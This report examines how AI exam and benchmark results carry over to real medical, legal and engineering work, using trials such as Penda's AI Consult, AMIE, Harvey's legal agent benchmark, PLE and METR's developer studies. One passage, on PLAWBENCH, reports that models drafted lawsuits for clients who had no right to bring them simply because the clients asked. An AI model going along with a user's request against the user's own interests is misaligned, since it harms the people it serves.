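Officers often didn't follow the tool's advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent, and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 28.4 per cent. An officer may have had good reasons that weren't in the notes, such as a patient being unable to afford the recommended test, but it's hard to believe this explains most of the rest.

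Officers also accepted some bad advice. In a separate safety study of AI Consult described by Sivanathan and colleagues, the tool gave harmful recommendations in 7.8 per cent of visits, most often by suggesting an unsuitable drug or omitting a critical possible diagnosis. Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 59 per cent of those visits, or nearly one visit in 20 overall. Reviewers found no patient who came to harm as a result. Still, calling a model ready for use "with a clinician in the loop" relies on the clinician to tell good advice from bad, and clinicians at Penda often failed to do so.

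A second explanation is that the tool changed the notes more than the care. Officers could copy its suggestions straight into the record, which would raise the ratings whether or not the patient's treatment changed. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear differences between the groups in specific decisions, such as giving antibiotics for a fever, starting treatment for high blood pressure or referring a malnourished child. But some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients and could easily have missed a real improvement. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, which is more than the model cost to run.

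Third, most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever happens there, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's announcement. Penda also audits its officers' work regularly, so its care may already have been better than the care at most clinics in the region.

The trial's 14-day follow-up was also short. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, and the trial might well have recorded a success despite the missed heart defect.

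GPT-4o is far behind current models, and a newer model would probably give better advice. But officers would be no more willing to take that advice, and it would not change the outcome for patients with colds, which clear up on their own.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE, a chatbot that takes medical histories, had outperformed doctors in consultations with actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with patients who had urgent care appointments at a large primary care practice in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked about the problem and offered some possible diagnoses, and the patient's clinician then received the transcript and a summary.

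The patients were a selected group. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. They also had to have a single main complaint, speak English as their primary language, use the clinic's online portal and own a computer, not just a phone. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 140 of the patients agreed to take part. Of these, 114 started a chat, 100 finished one, and 98 of those then saw a clinician. They were younger than the clinic's usual patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

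Two people dropped out mid-chat because their real concern differed from the one on their chart and fell under the exclusions. A doctor watched every chat live, ready to stop it if the patient seemed at risk. No doctor needed to stop a chat, but doctors stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops among patients without emergencies could still be as high as about 3 in 100.

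AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients, and its first choice was right for 55. Internal medicine specialists then compared its diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without knowing which was which. They saw no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Both qualities depend on knowing the patient and the local health system.

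This is a good result for a model with no special medical training, and it is better evidence than any consultation with an actor. But the clinicians' opinions weren't independent of AMIE's, since most of those who answered a survey had read its transcript before the visit. Clinicians could also examine the patient. For 52 patients, no test ever confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE was judged against a clinician's opinion that its own list may have influenced. Its accuracy tended to be higher for these patients than for those with a confirming test.

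### Autonomous primary care by video and phone

In the other prominent study, Saenz and colleagues (2026) examined a telemedicine service's AI system that was meant to work without a doctor. They compared its leading diagnosis with that of a clinician who hadn't seen it, and the two matched in 96.3 per cent of 1,094 encounters. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that this figure covers only cases in which the system's confidence passed a threshold set in advance. Agreement was 87.0 per cent in cases below the threshold.

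The threshold was somewhat useful. It screened out 82 per cent of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true one, and the rate of disagreement was 13.0 per cent below it, compared with 3.7 per cent above. A system that passes doubtful cases to a doctor does part of what a good professional does, and a service could run it that way.

The earlier selection of cases is harder to defend as a model of practice. The study included only encounters about a single problem in which the clinician had reached a fairly definite view, so it excluded patients with several vague complaints and patients whose doctors were unsure. In a real service, nobody has sorted the clear cases from the unclear ones beforehand, and doing so is a large part of the job. Agreement with a clinician is also a weaker standard than the patient's later outcome, because the AI and the clinician can make the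 same mistake.

### How many trials there are

Most research on medical AI has not used data from real patients. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,857 used simulated scenarios. The remaining 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials, or about one in every 240 of all the studies. At least a quarter of all the studies had a sample smaller than 30. A language model helped to sort the papers, so the counts may be slightly off, but no plausible error would change the overall pattern.

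The same review gathered 1,046 direct comparisons between models and people. The models outperformed people in 33 per cent, and the result depended heavily on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. Most of the models were from OpenAI, and many are now obsolete, so this figure is a poor estimate of how a current model would perform.

More trials have appeared since the review's cut-off. Agweyu and colleagues ran one and cite two more, both from 2026. One tested a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist, and the other tested a primary care chatbot designed with the local community. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models but still called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. It recommends larger trials at several hospitals,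 in routine care, with safety and errors among the main outcomes.

Many of these trials are small. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* covers a different set of 19 trials, eight of which used language models. Eleven of the 19 reported a positive main result, but the median trial had 335 participants. That can be enough to show that a tool changes what clinicians write or how satisfied patients are. But at Penda's rate of treatment failure, half of that group, about 168 patients, would have only three or four failures, too few to show even that a tool had halved the rate.

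## How did bar exam success carry over to legal work?

GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, but its score was close to that of an average new lawyer, well short of the top 10 per cent. Newer models can do most of what a legal assignment requires, though they seldom finish one without leaving something out. The best evidence that AI helps with legal work comes from randomised trials in which law students worked faster with it and, with newer tools, also produced better work.

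### GPT-4's percentile

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, in the top 10 per cent of candidates. Most states that use the exam require 270, so GPT-4 passed comfortably. GPT-4's percentile depends on which candidates it is compared with.

NCBE, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, found a likely source in unofficial charts based on the Illinois bar exam. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez worked out where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

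| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows assume that scores follow a bell curve. First-time candidates average 287.6, and Martínez inferred the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate. The percentiles in the paper imply that it is about 35. GPT-4's distance above the average, in standard deviations, is then:

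z = (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30

About 62 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point, which puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates. About 31 per cent of first-timers score below 270 and fail, so 69 per cent pass. Those who passed but scored below GPT-4 make up 62 − 31 = 31 per cent of all first-timers, or 31/69 = 45 per cent of those who passed. The paper's abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, which matches its table for a score of 300.

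The 15th percentile for the written half is probably a little too low. Martínez calculated it after removing everyone who scored below 135 on that half. This removed some people who passed the exam, because strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays.

Martínez also checked the score itself and found that GPT-4 answered 75.6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, almost exactly the original result. But its score depended on the instructions. It got 70.9 per cent right with bare instructions and 79.5 per cent with worked examples and other guidance, which raised it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time test-takers on that section.

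The essay marks are harder to check. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) report in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* that two of them marked GPT-4's answers by comparing them with good answers from real candidates. Martínez objects that the markers had no official marking guide or examiner training, and that nobody knows what marks the good answers had received.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the official marking, but say they marked conservatively and that colleagues who checked samples gave the same marks or higher. Their main claim is only that GPT-4 passed, and the 90th percentile figure appeared in a footnote to an early draft. By their count, GPT-4 earned 157 points on the multiple-choice half, so it needed 113 on the written half to reach a passing score of 270. They gave it 140, an average of 4.2 out of 6 per answer, when 3.4 would have been enough. Their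 marking would have to be badly wrong for GPT-4 to have failed, but a smaller error could easily change its percentile.

### Multiple choice and long answers

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between multiple-choice and written answers on Indian legal exams. Models took four multiple-choice exams that India uses to select law students and judges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average score of the top human candidates on all four.

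Three models then took essay papers from the exam that lawyers must pass to file cases in India's Supreme Court. Five lawyers with that qualification marked the models' answers and those of the top human candidate, without being told which were which. All five gave the human a higher total than any of the models. Gemini came closest, averaging 203 marks over three papers against the human's 228.

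The two were level on professional ethics. Juvekar and colleagues also describe the leading cases exam as a statistical tie, but only one of the five markers scored it that way. The others put the human 12 to 18 marks ahead. Markers complained that the models left out decisive precedents and padded their answers. Some answers opened with phrases like "As an aspiring Advocate on Record", which probably revealed that a model had written them.

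Gemini 2.5 Pro lost to the best candidate of the year, but it might still have beaten most of the people who passed. It is also now far behind the best models. The study left out the exam's drafting paper because, in a pilot, the examiner judged Gemini's draft "not evaluable" for ignoring the court's required format. Gemini had no document templates, so ordinary legal software might solve this problem.

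### Invented cases in court

In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records at least six in the lawyers' filing. When the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The legal data company Vaquill analysed the 2,184 cases in the database as of 10 October. Of those, 1,492 came from the United States. People without a lawyer made 885 of the American filings, and lawyers were involved in 587.

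The count doesn't show how often AI makes things up, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. By early October 2026, American courts had dealt with 361 cases involving lawyers that year. The rate would be about one case for every 2,800 filings if lawyers had used AI for a million filings in that time, or one for every 28,000 if they had used it for ten million. Under either assumption, the true rate of invented citations would be higher, because the database includes only those that a court noticed and discussed.

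The same problem affects comparisons between groups. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90 per cent of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. But small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so this figure may not mean that their lawyers are more careless than others. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64 of 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers, and warns against reading these figures as error rates.

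Trends are also hard to interpret. The number of American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, but Charlotin started the database in April 2025, when courts were also becoming more alert to the problem. The worldwide quarterly count then fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, which Charlotin attributes to better models and tools. Use of AI was probably still growing, so the rate per filing would have fallen faster than the count. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

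Every invented citation that reaches a judge also involves a person who didn't check it. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, and lawyers had a duty to do it long before AI. So the database is better evidence of how people supervise AI than of how well AI knows the law.

These cases still point to a gap in the bar exam, whose practical tasks come with a library of all the law candidates need. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to bring in outside law and were surprised that it mostly kept to the library. A model that can work from a supplied library may still make up a case when a lawyer asks for a precedent that doesn't exist.

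### Errors in legal research tools

Legal publishers sell research tools that search a database of real cases before they answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. According to UNC Law Library's summary in *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of their answers. GPT-4 without such a database did worse.

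Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. A tool can therefore have a high hallucination rate without inventing any cases. Some questions also contained a false premise, such as a ruling that a court never made, so the rates for ordinary questions may be lower. The tools have also changed since the 2024 tests.

In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a Westlaw tool, a federal appeals court warned that the risk of mistakes remains even with products from trusted legal publishers. A single case can't show how often current tools make mistakes, but it does show that a tool's output still needs checking even when the tool draws on a real database.

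A citation to a real case that doesn't support the argument can also be harder to catch than a citation to a made-up case. A lawyer can find out whether a case exists by searching for its name, but she has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument.

### Clients who leave things out

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PLAWBENCH*, tested whether models can work with clients' own accounts of their problems. Their 850 questions, based on Chinese cases and consultations, cover three kinds of work:

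- In 60 consultations, a client tells a confused or incomplete story, and the model earns marks for asking about the missing facts that would decide the case.
- In 750 case analyses, the facts are mostly clear and the model has to apply the law.
- In 40 drafting tasks, the model turns a client's rambling account into a court document.

The models' rankings changed a lot between tasks. GPT-5 and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 both scored 62.9 per cent on case analysis, but on consultations GPT-5 scored 78.7 per cent and Ernie 27.8 per cent. A law firm that compared them on cases with the facts supplied would have found them equal. The KlinikeBench study of medical consultations similarly found that two models looked alike until they had to talk to the patient.

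GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score, 69.7 per cent, but its lead over GPT-5 is doubtful. GPT-5.2's reported drafting score is 68.6 per cent, but its scores for the two kinds of document, 58.3 and 63.4, average about 61. With that average, GPT-5 would be slightly ahead overall.

In the drafting tasks, the models often did what the client asked when a lawyer should have objected. They would draft a lawsuit for someone with no right to bring it, or address it to the wrong court. They scored lowest on finding the right statutes, where no model exceeded 54 per cent, and the GPT models sometimes cited laws that China had repealed. A search tool might fix the errors with statutes, but it wouldn't stop a model from drafting a lawsuit for a client who has no case.

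Shi and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 Pro to mark the answers. Its marks correlated with those of human experts at 0.81 for case analysis, 0.72 for drafting and 0.86 for consultations. That is good agreement, but Gemini 3.0 Pro was also one of the models tested, and came fourth. No lawyers took the test for comparison.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

The most demanding test of legal work comes from Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, describe 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. Each task resembles an assignment from a partner to a junior lawyer:

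1. The model receives a short instruction, about 50 words on average, and a folder of the client's documents.
2. It searches the folder and decides which documents matter.
3. It writes a piece of work, such as a memo or a contract.
4. Other language models mark the work against yes-or-no rubric criteria, about 60 per task. The task counts as passed only if the work meets every one.

One task concerns the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The partner wants to know which of the company's contracts a change of owner would affect. The folder contains eight important contracts among other papers, and the model has to write a report with a recommendation on each risk. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues.

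This is much closer to a lawyer's job than the bar exam is, because the model has to pick out the relevant facts itself. But the folder, like the File in the bar exam's performance test, contains everything the model needs, and the model can't call the client or ask the partner. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can find and weigh facts in documents, but not whether it asks someone else when it should.

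Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results for 44 models on 120 private tasks, as of 19 November. The last column of this table shows the expected pass rate if a model's mistakes were spread randomly across 60 criteria per task.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks fully passed | Expected with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 10% |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% | 9% |
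| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.8% | 17.5% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | 4% |

Gemini 4 Argon, the top-scoring model, met 96.3 per cent of the criteria but fully passed only 27.1 per cent of the tasks. With 120 tasks, the pass rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the model's small lead over the next few is weak evidence that it is better.

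### From 96 per cent to 27 per cent

If a model has a 96.3 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, and each is independent of the others, its chance of meeting all 60 is:

0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10

Gemini 4 Argon did almost three times as well as this because its mistakes came in clusters. They clustered partly because several criteria often depend on the same discovery. In the company purchase, each legal issue has between four and nine criteria, covering the facts, the seriousness of the risk, the money at stake and what to do. A model that overlooks a contract will fail most of the criteria for that issue. In the extreme case, the model would get each issue either entirely right or entirely wrong. If each task had ten issues with six criteria each, it would then pass 0.963¹⁰, or 69 per cent, of the tasks. The actual result lies between the two extremes.

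Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and a model meets 99 per cent of the criteria on those and 93.6 per cent on the hard ones. It meets 96.3 per cent overall, but passes only 55 per cent of the easy tasks and 2 per cent of the hard ones, or 28 per cent in total, which is close to what Vals AI found. The results show some sign of such differences, since models passed an average of 30.5 per cent of tasks in energy and natural resources, against about 12 per cent of all tasks. But the 120 tasks cover so many areas of law that only a handful concern energy.

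If a model's mistakes were independent, it would have to meet 99.8 per cent of the criteria to pass 90 per cent of the tasks (0.9 to the power of 1/60). That means cutting its failures from 37 per 1,000 criteria to about 2. If mistakes always came in clusters of six, 99 per cent would be enough. In either case, a model that meets nearly all the criteria can still be far from passing 90 per cent of the tasks.

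### Is it fair to give no partial credit?

Grupen and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a report that identifies eight of ten risks is not 80 per cent useful. A missing risk could change the price of the deal, or come to light only after the client has signed. This is a good argument when the client will act on the work as it stands.

It is weaker when a lawyer will review the work first, as law firms do with drafts by junior lawyers. At 96.3 per cent, a draft fails about two of 60 criteria on average. Some of these failures could be trivial, because the rubrics cover formatting choices as well as legal conclusions.

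The value of such a draft depends mostly on how long it takes to check. Suppose a lawyer would need ten hours to write a report alone. If she can check the model's draft in three hours, and needs another hour to correct it 73 per cent of the time, the job takes her 3.7 hours on average. The model saves her more than six hours even though most of its drafts need correcting. But if the only way to find a missing contract is to reread the whole folder, checking might take eight hours. She would then save just over one hour, and a lawyer in a hurry might skip the check.

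As with KlinikeBench, there is no human score for comparison. A lawyer who independently met each of 60 criteria 98 per cent of the time would fully pass only 30 per cent of the tasks. But the result shows that a firm shouldn't send the models' work to clients without reading it first.

### Mistakes in the test

All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies errors in the test itself. Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks, about 0.2 per cent of all the criteria, after finding that no answer could meet them. But if each belonged to a different task, 14 per cent of the tasks in the first version would have been impossible to pass.

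Mistakes in marking have a similar effect. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark every piece of work, and the final score is the average of their pass rates. If a marker wrongly fails 1 per cent of the criteria that are met, a perfect piece of work with 60 criteria will pass only about 55 per cent of the time (0.99⁶⁰). Markers can also be too generous, which raises scores. Vals AI fixed one fault that had stopped the markers from seeing insertions and deletions in edited contracts.

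Rankings depend on the set-up too. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports a test in July that used different software, a single marker (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and none of Harvey's tools for producing documents. Claude Fable 5 came first with 14.2 per cent, almost twice the score of the next model. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 5.0 per cent on Vals AI's board in November and came 37th of 44. The newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at law, so most of the difference probably comes from the set-ups. A firm that plans to use software different from that in both tests can't rely on either ranking.

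The best published score has risen quickly, from 7.1 per cent in May to 27.1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved the May score, reported in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). Because the set-up changed, it is impossible to say how much of the rise is due to better models, though some of it surely is.

Grupen and colleagues also reported in May that different models led in different areas of law, and concluded that firms should use several. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5.5 led in some areas but passed only 2.1 per cent of the tasks overall, which would be two or three out of 120, so one or two more passes could have changed which model led in an area.

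Muse Ember met 95.5 per cent of the criteria, taking about six minutes and costing 12 cents per task. At that price, a draft is worth having if it saves a lawyer even a few minutes.

### People working with AI

In 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first randomised trial of how AI affects legal work, described in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and the researchers marked the results without knowing who had used it. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster on every task, but the quality of their work improved only slightly, and not on every task. The weakest students' work improved the most.

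This benefit is much smaller than GPT-4's bar exam result might suggest. If the model had been better at legal work than 90 per cent of new lawyers, students could have greatly improved their work by copying its answers.

Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), in which Schwarcz and colleagues gave older law students six tasks, such as analysing a complaint and writing a persuasive letter. Some students used o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, some used Vincent AI, a legal research tool that searches a database of real sources, and some used no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks. Where the gains were clear, they ranged from 38 to 115 per cent with Vincent AI and from 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview.

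Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but included some invented material. Those who used Vincent, which searches real sources, included about as much invented material as students who had no AI. This suggests that such a search can limit invented citations even for inexperienced users.

Both trials used law students and made-up assignments, so no client's case depended on the work. Experienced lawyers might gain less because they make fewer mistakes to begin with, or more because they would spot the model's errors sooner. Students decided which of the AI's suggestions to keep, so the results support giving the tools to people with legal training. The trials didn't test how well the tools would serve someone who goes to court without a lawyer.

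## How do exam and benchmark scores compare with engineering work?

AI models answer most textbook engineering questions correctly, but the best one earns only about half the points on realistic design assignments. No field study seems to have examined how AI affects licensed engineers' work on live projects. There is much better evidence about AI's use at work in software, which has no licensing exam. In a randomised trial in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Newer tools probably do save them time.

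### Exam questions

The best-known tests of chatbots on US engineering licensing exams date from 2023. *Performance of ChatGPT on the US Fundamentals of Engineering Exam* covered the environmental version of the FE, which candidates take around the end of a degree. *Can AI Chatbots Pass the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE)* compared ChatGPT-4 with Google's Bard on a broader set of FE questions. ChatGPT-4 got at least half the questions right in every area except structural design and geotechnical engineering. Both chatbots got every structural design question wrong and every ethics question right. However, most areas had only about five questions, so a model that can answer 40 per cent of the questions in an area would still have an 8 per cent chance of getting all five wrong.

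Both chatbots are long obsolete, and nobody seems to have published FE or PE scores for current models, though they would probably pass the FE. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), which has more than 57,000 questions in nine fields of engineering, found that GPT-5 and other leading models performed close to expert level.

Diagrams may be a weak point. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (Culleton and Chang, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on 25 problems in statics, the study of forces on objects that don't move. ChatGPT solved all 25 as text, 17 when the researchers put the information in a drawing, and 15 when they also changed the numbers. The perfect score means little, because ChatGPT had written the problems. Culleton and Chang attribute the drop to weak multi-step reasoning, not misread drawings. But ChatGPT had solved the same multi-step problems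 as text, so trouble reading the drawings seems at least as likely.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) is a larger test, with 433 real exam questions in electrical and computer engineering. Many of them require reading a circuit diagram or a waveform. The models fell into two tiers of accuracy, and whether the questions were in Persian or English made little difference.

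### What design adds to calculation

Suppose a beam rests on a support at each end and carries an even load of w per metre over a span of L metres. The largest bending moment it has to resist is:

M = wL²/8

An exam question might give a load of 10 kilonewtons per metre and a span of 6 metres, which makes the answer 45 kilonewton-metres. An engineer designing a roof has to find both numbers first. If snow can drift against a taller building next door and raise the load to 15, the beam has to resist 67.5. If the drawings are out of date and the span is really 7 metres, the beam has to resist about 61 even under the original load. A model that applied the formula correctly to the exam's numbers would design a beam too weak for either case.

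The correct design values also depend on location. Building codes set minimum snow loads, and local authorities often amend the codes, so a design that is legal in one town may not be legal in the next. Requirements can also conflict. A deeper beam is stronger, but it may leave no room for the ducts another engineer has planned.

A licensed engineer signs the design and is responsible for it. She could lose her licence if she approves an unsafe roof, which gives her a good reason to visit the site when a drawing looks wrong. A model faces no such penalty, so the engineer who signs its work has to find its mistakes.

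### Realistic design tasks

*Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine fields. Simulations and other programs check whether each design meets its requirements, so designs don't have to match a single correct answer. The tasks are still fairly self-contained, with instructions that average about a page.

In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 85 longer assignments. Each comes with a folder of files, about 60 on average, including drawings, spreadsheets and superseded versions. In one assignment, a manager won't send out a cost estimate until someone has compared it with the plans. The model has to find the right quantities in three drainage drawings, correct the total and write a memo for the manager to sign.

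Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average score, 50.6 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 48.3 per cent. Opus 5.5's scores varied by field:

| Field | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 18 | 69.9% |
| Electrical | 27 | 50.7% |
| Structural | 10 | 46.6% |
| Mechanical | 30 | 40.5% |

Practising engineers wrote 44 of the assignments from start to finish. For the other 41, engineers wrote the brief, one AI agent built the task and a second tried to solve it. Whenever the second agent did too well, the first made the task harder. This pushes scores down, so the 53.1 per cent that Opus 5.5 scored on the engineers' own tasks is a better guide to how it would do on ordinary assignments than the 48.0 per cent it scored on the AI-built ones. All ten structural tasks are AI-built, which makes the comparison between fields slightly unfair.

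### What a score of 50 per cent means

For the engineers' own tasks, the score is the share of rubric criteria met, weighted by importance. Most of the other tasks use this formula:

s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

Here p is the share of all constraints the design meets. G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint (the safety and feasibility requirements) and 0 otherwise. O′ measures how economical the design is, from 0 for an ordinary design that follows the rules to 1 for the theoretical best.

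Suppose no acceptable design could cost less than $80,000 and an ordinary one costs $100,000. To find O′, Han and colleagues first divide $80,000 by the cost of each design, which gives 0.80 for the ordinary design and 0.889 for one costing $90,000. The $90,000 design's O′ is 0.44 because 0.889 is 44 per cent of the way from 0.80 to 1.

| Design | Constraints met | Every hard constraint met? | Score |
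|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a safety requirement | 91% | No | 0.36 |
| Ordinary, costs $100,000 | 100% | Yes | 0.40 |
| Economical, costs $90,000 | 100% | Yes | 0.67 |

An owner could build the second design but not the first, although their scores are almost the same. An average score of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of the designs are usable. Opus 5.5's designs in this group met 91 per cent of their constraints on average, but only 41.3 per cent of the designs met every hard constraint.

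Han and colleagues don't report how engineers would score. An engineer's first draft might also break a rule or two, which is one reason firms have a colleague check it. The models also had no access to the grading program while they worked. A firm could run its own checking software and send the design back to the model with a list of faults, which might help a lot. However, Opus 5.5's scores on the same task typically differed by about 15 points between the best and worst of three attempts, so a firm that asked for one design couldn't count on getting an average one.

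Other new benchmarks cover parts of the job that PLE mostly leaves out. *EngiWorld* (2026) has 1,301 tasks that models carry out in 26 professional design programs. Models rarely completed the tasks that required coordinating several programs, as many real projects do. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which a model should ask for missing information, or decline to run a structural analysis until it has that information.

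*Buildrix* (2026) is the nearest thing to a field comparison. It gives models eight projects that building engineers have already completed and compares the models' work with the engineers' results, hours and costs. The design is good, but eight finished projects can't show what would happen if a firm used AI on a building that people were going to occupy.

### A randomised trial with software developers

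Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial that METR, the group behind the time-horizon measure, ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. The trial ran as follows:

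1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A random draw decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it to the project for review.
4. The developer reported the total time, including any changes the reviewer asked for.

When using AI, most developers worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows what each forecast or result implies for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

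| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The tools made the work take 19 per cent longer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected the tools to save time, and after the trial they still thought the tools had done so.

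Recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. They also had detailed knowledge of their projects, including unwritten conventions, that the AI lacked. A structural engineer who has worked on the same hospital for years has a similar advantage over a model given only its drawings.

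Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. AI might have helped much more with a small new project or with code the developers had never seen. The trial also had only 16 developers. Still, leading models at the time could solve 40 to 52 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark unaided, and neither the experts nor the developers foresaw that such models would slow the developers down.

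### The second trial

In August 2025, METR started a larger trial of newer tools with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the original developers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

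METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

Suppose, for example, that all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for a third of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would then save 17 per cent of her time overall. If she keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will show a saving of only 10 per cent.

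Later evidence points to larger gains, but it comes from self-reports rather than trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The developers in that trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, so self-reports like these are weak evidence.

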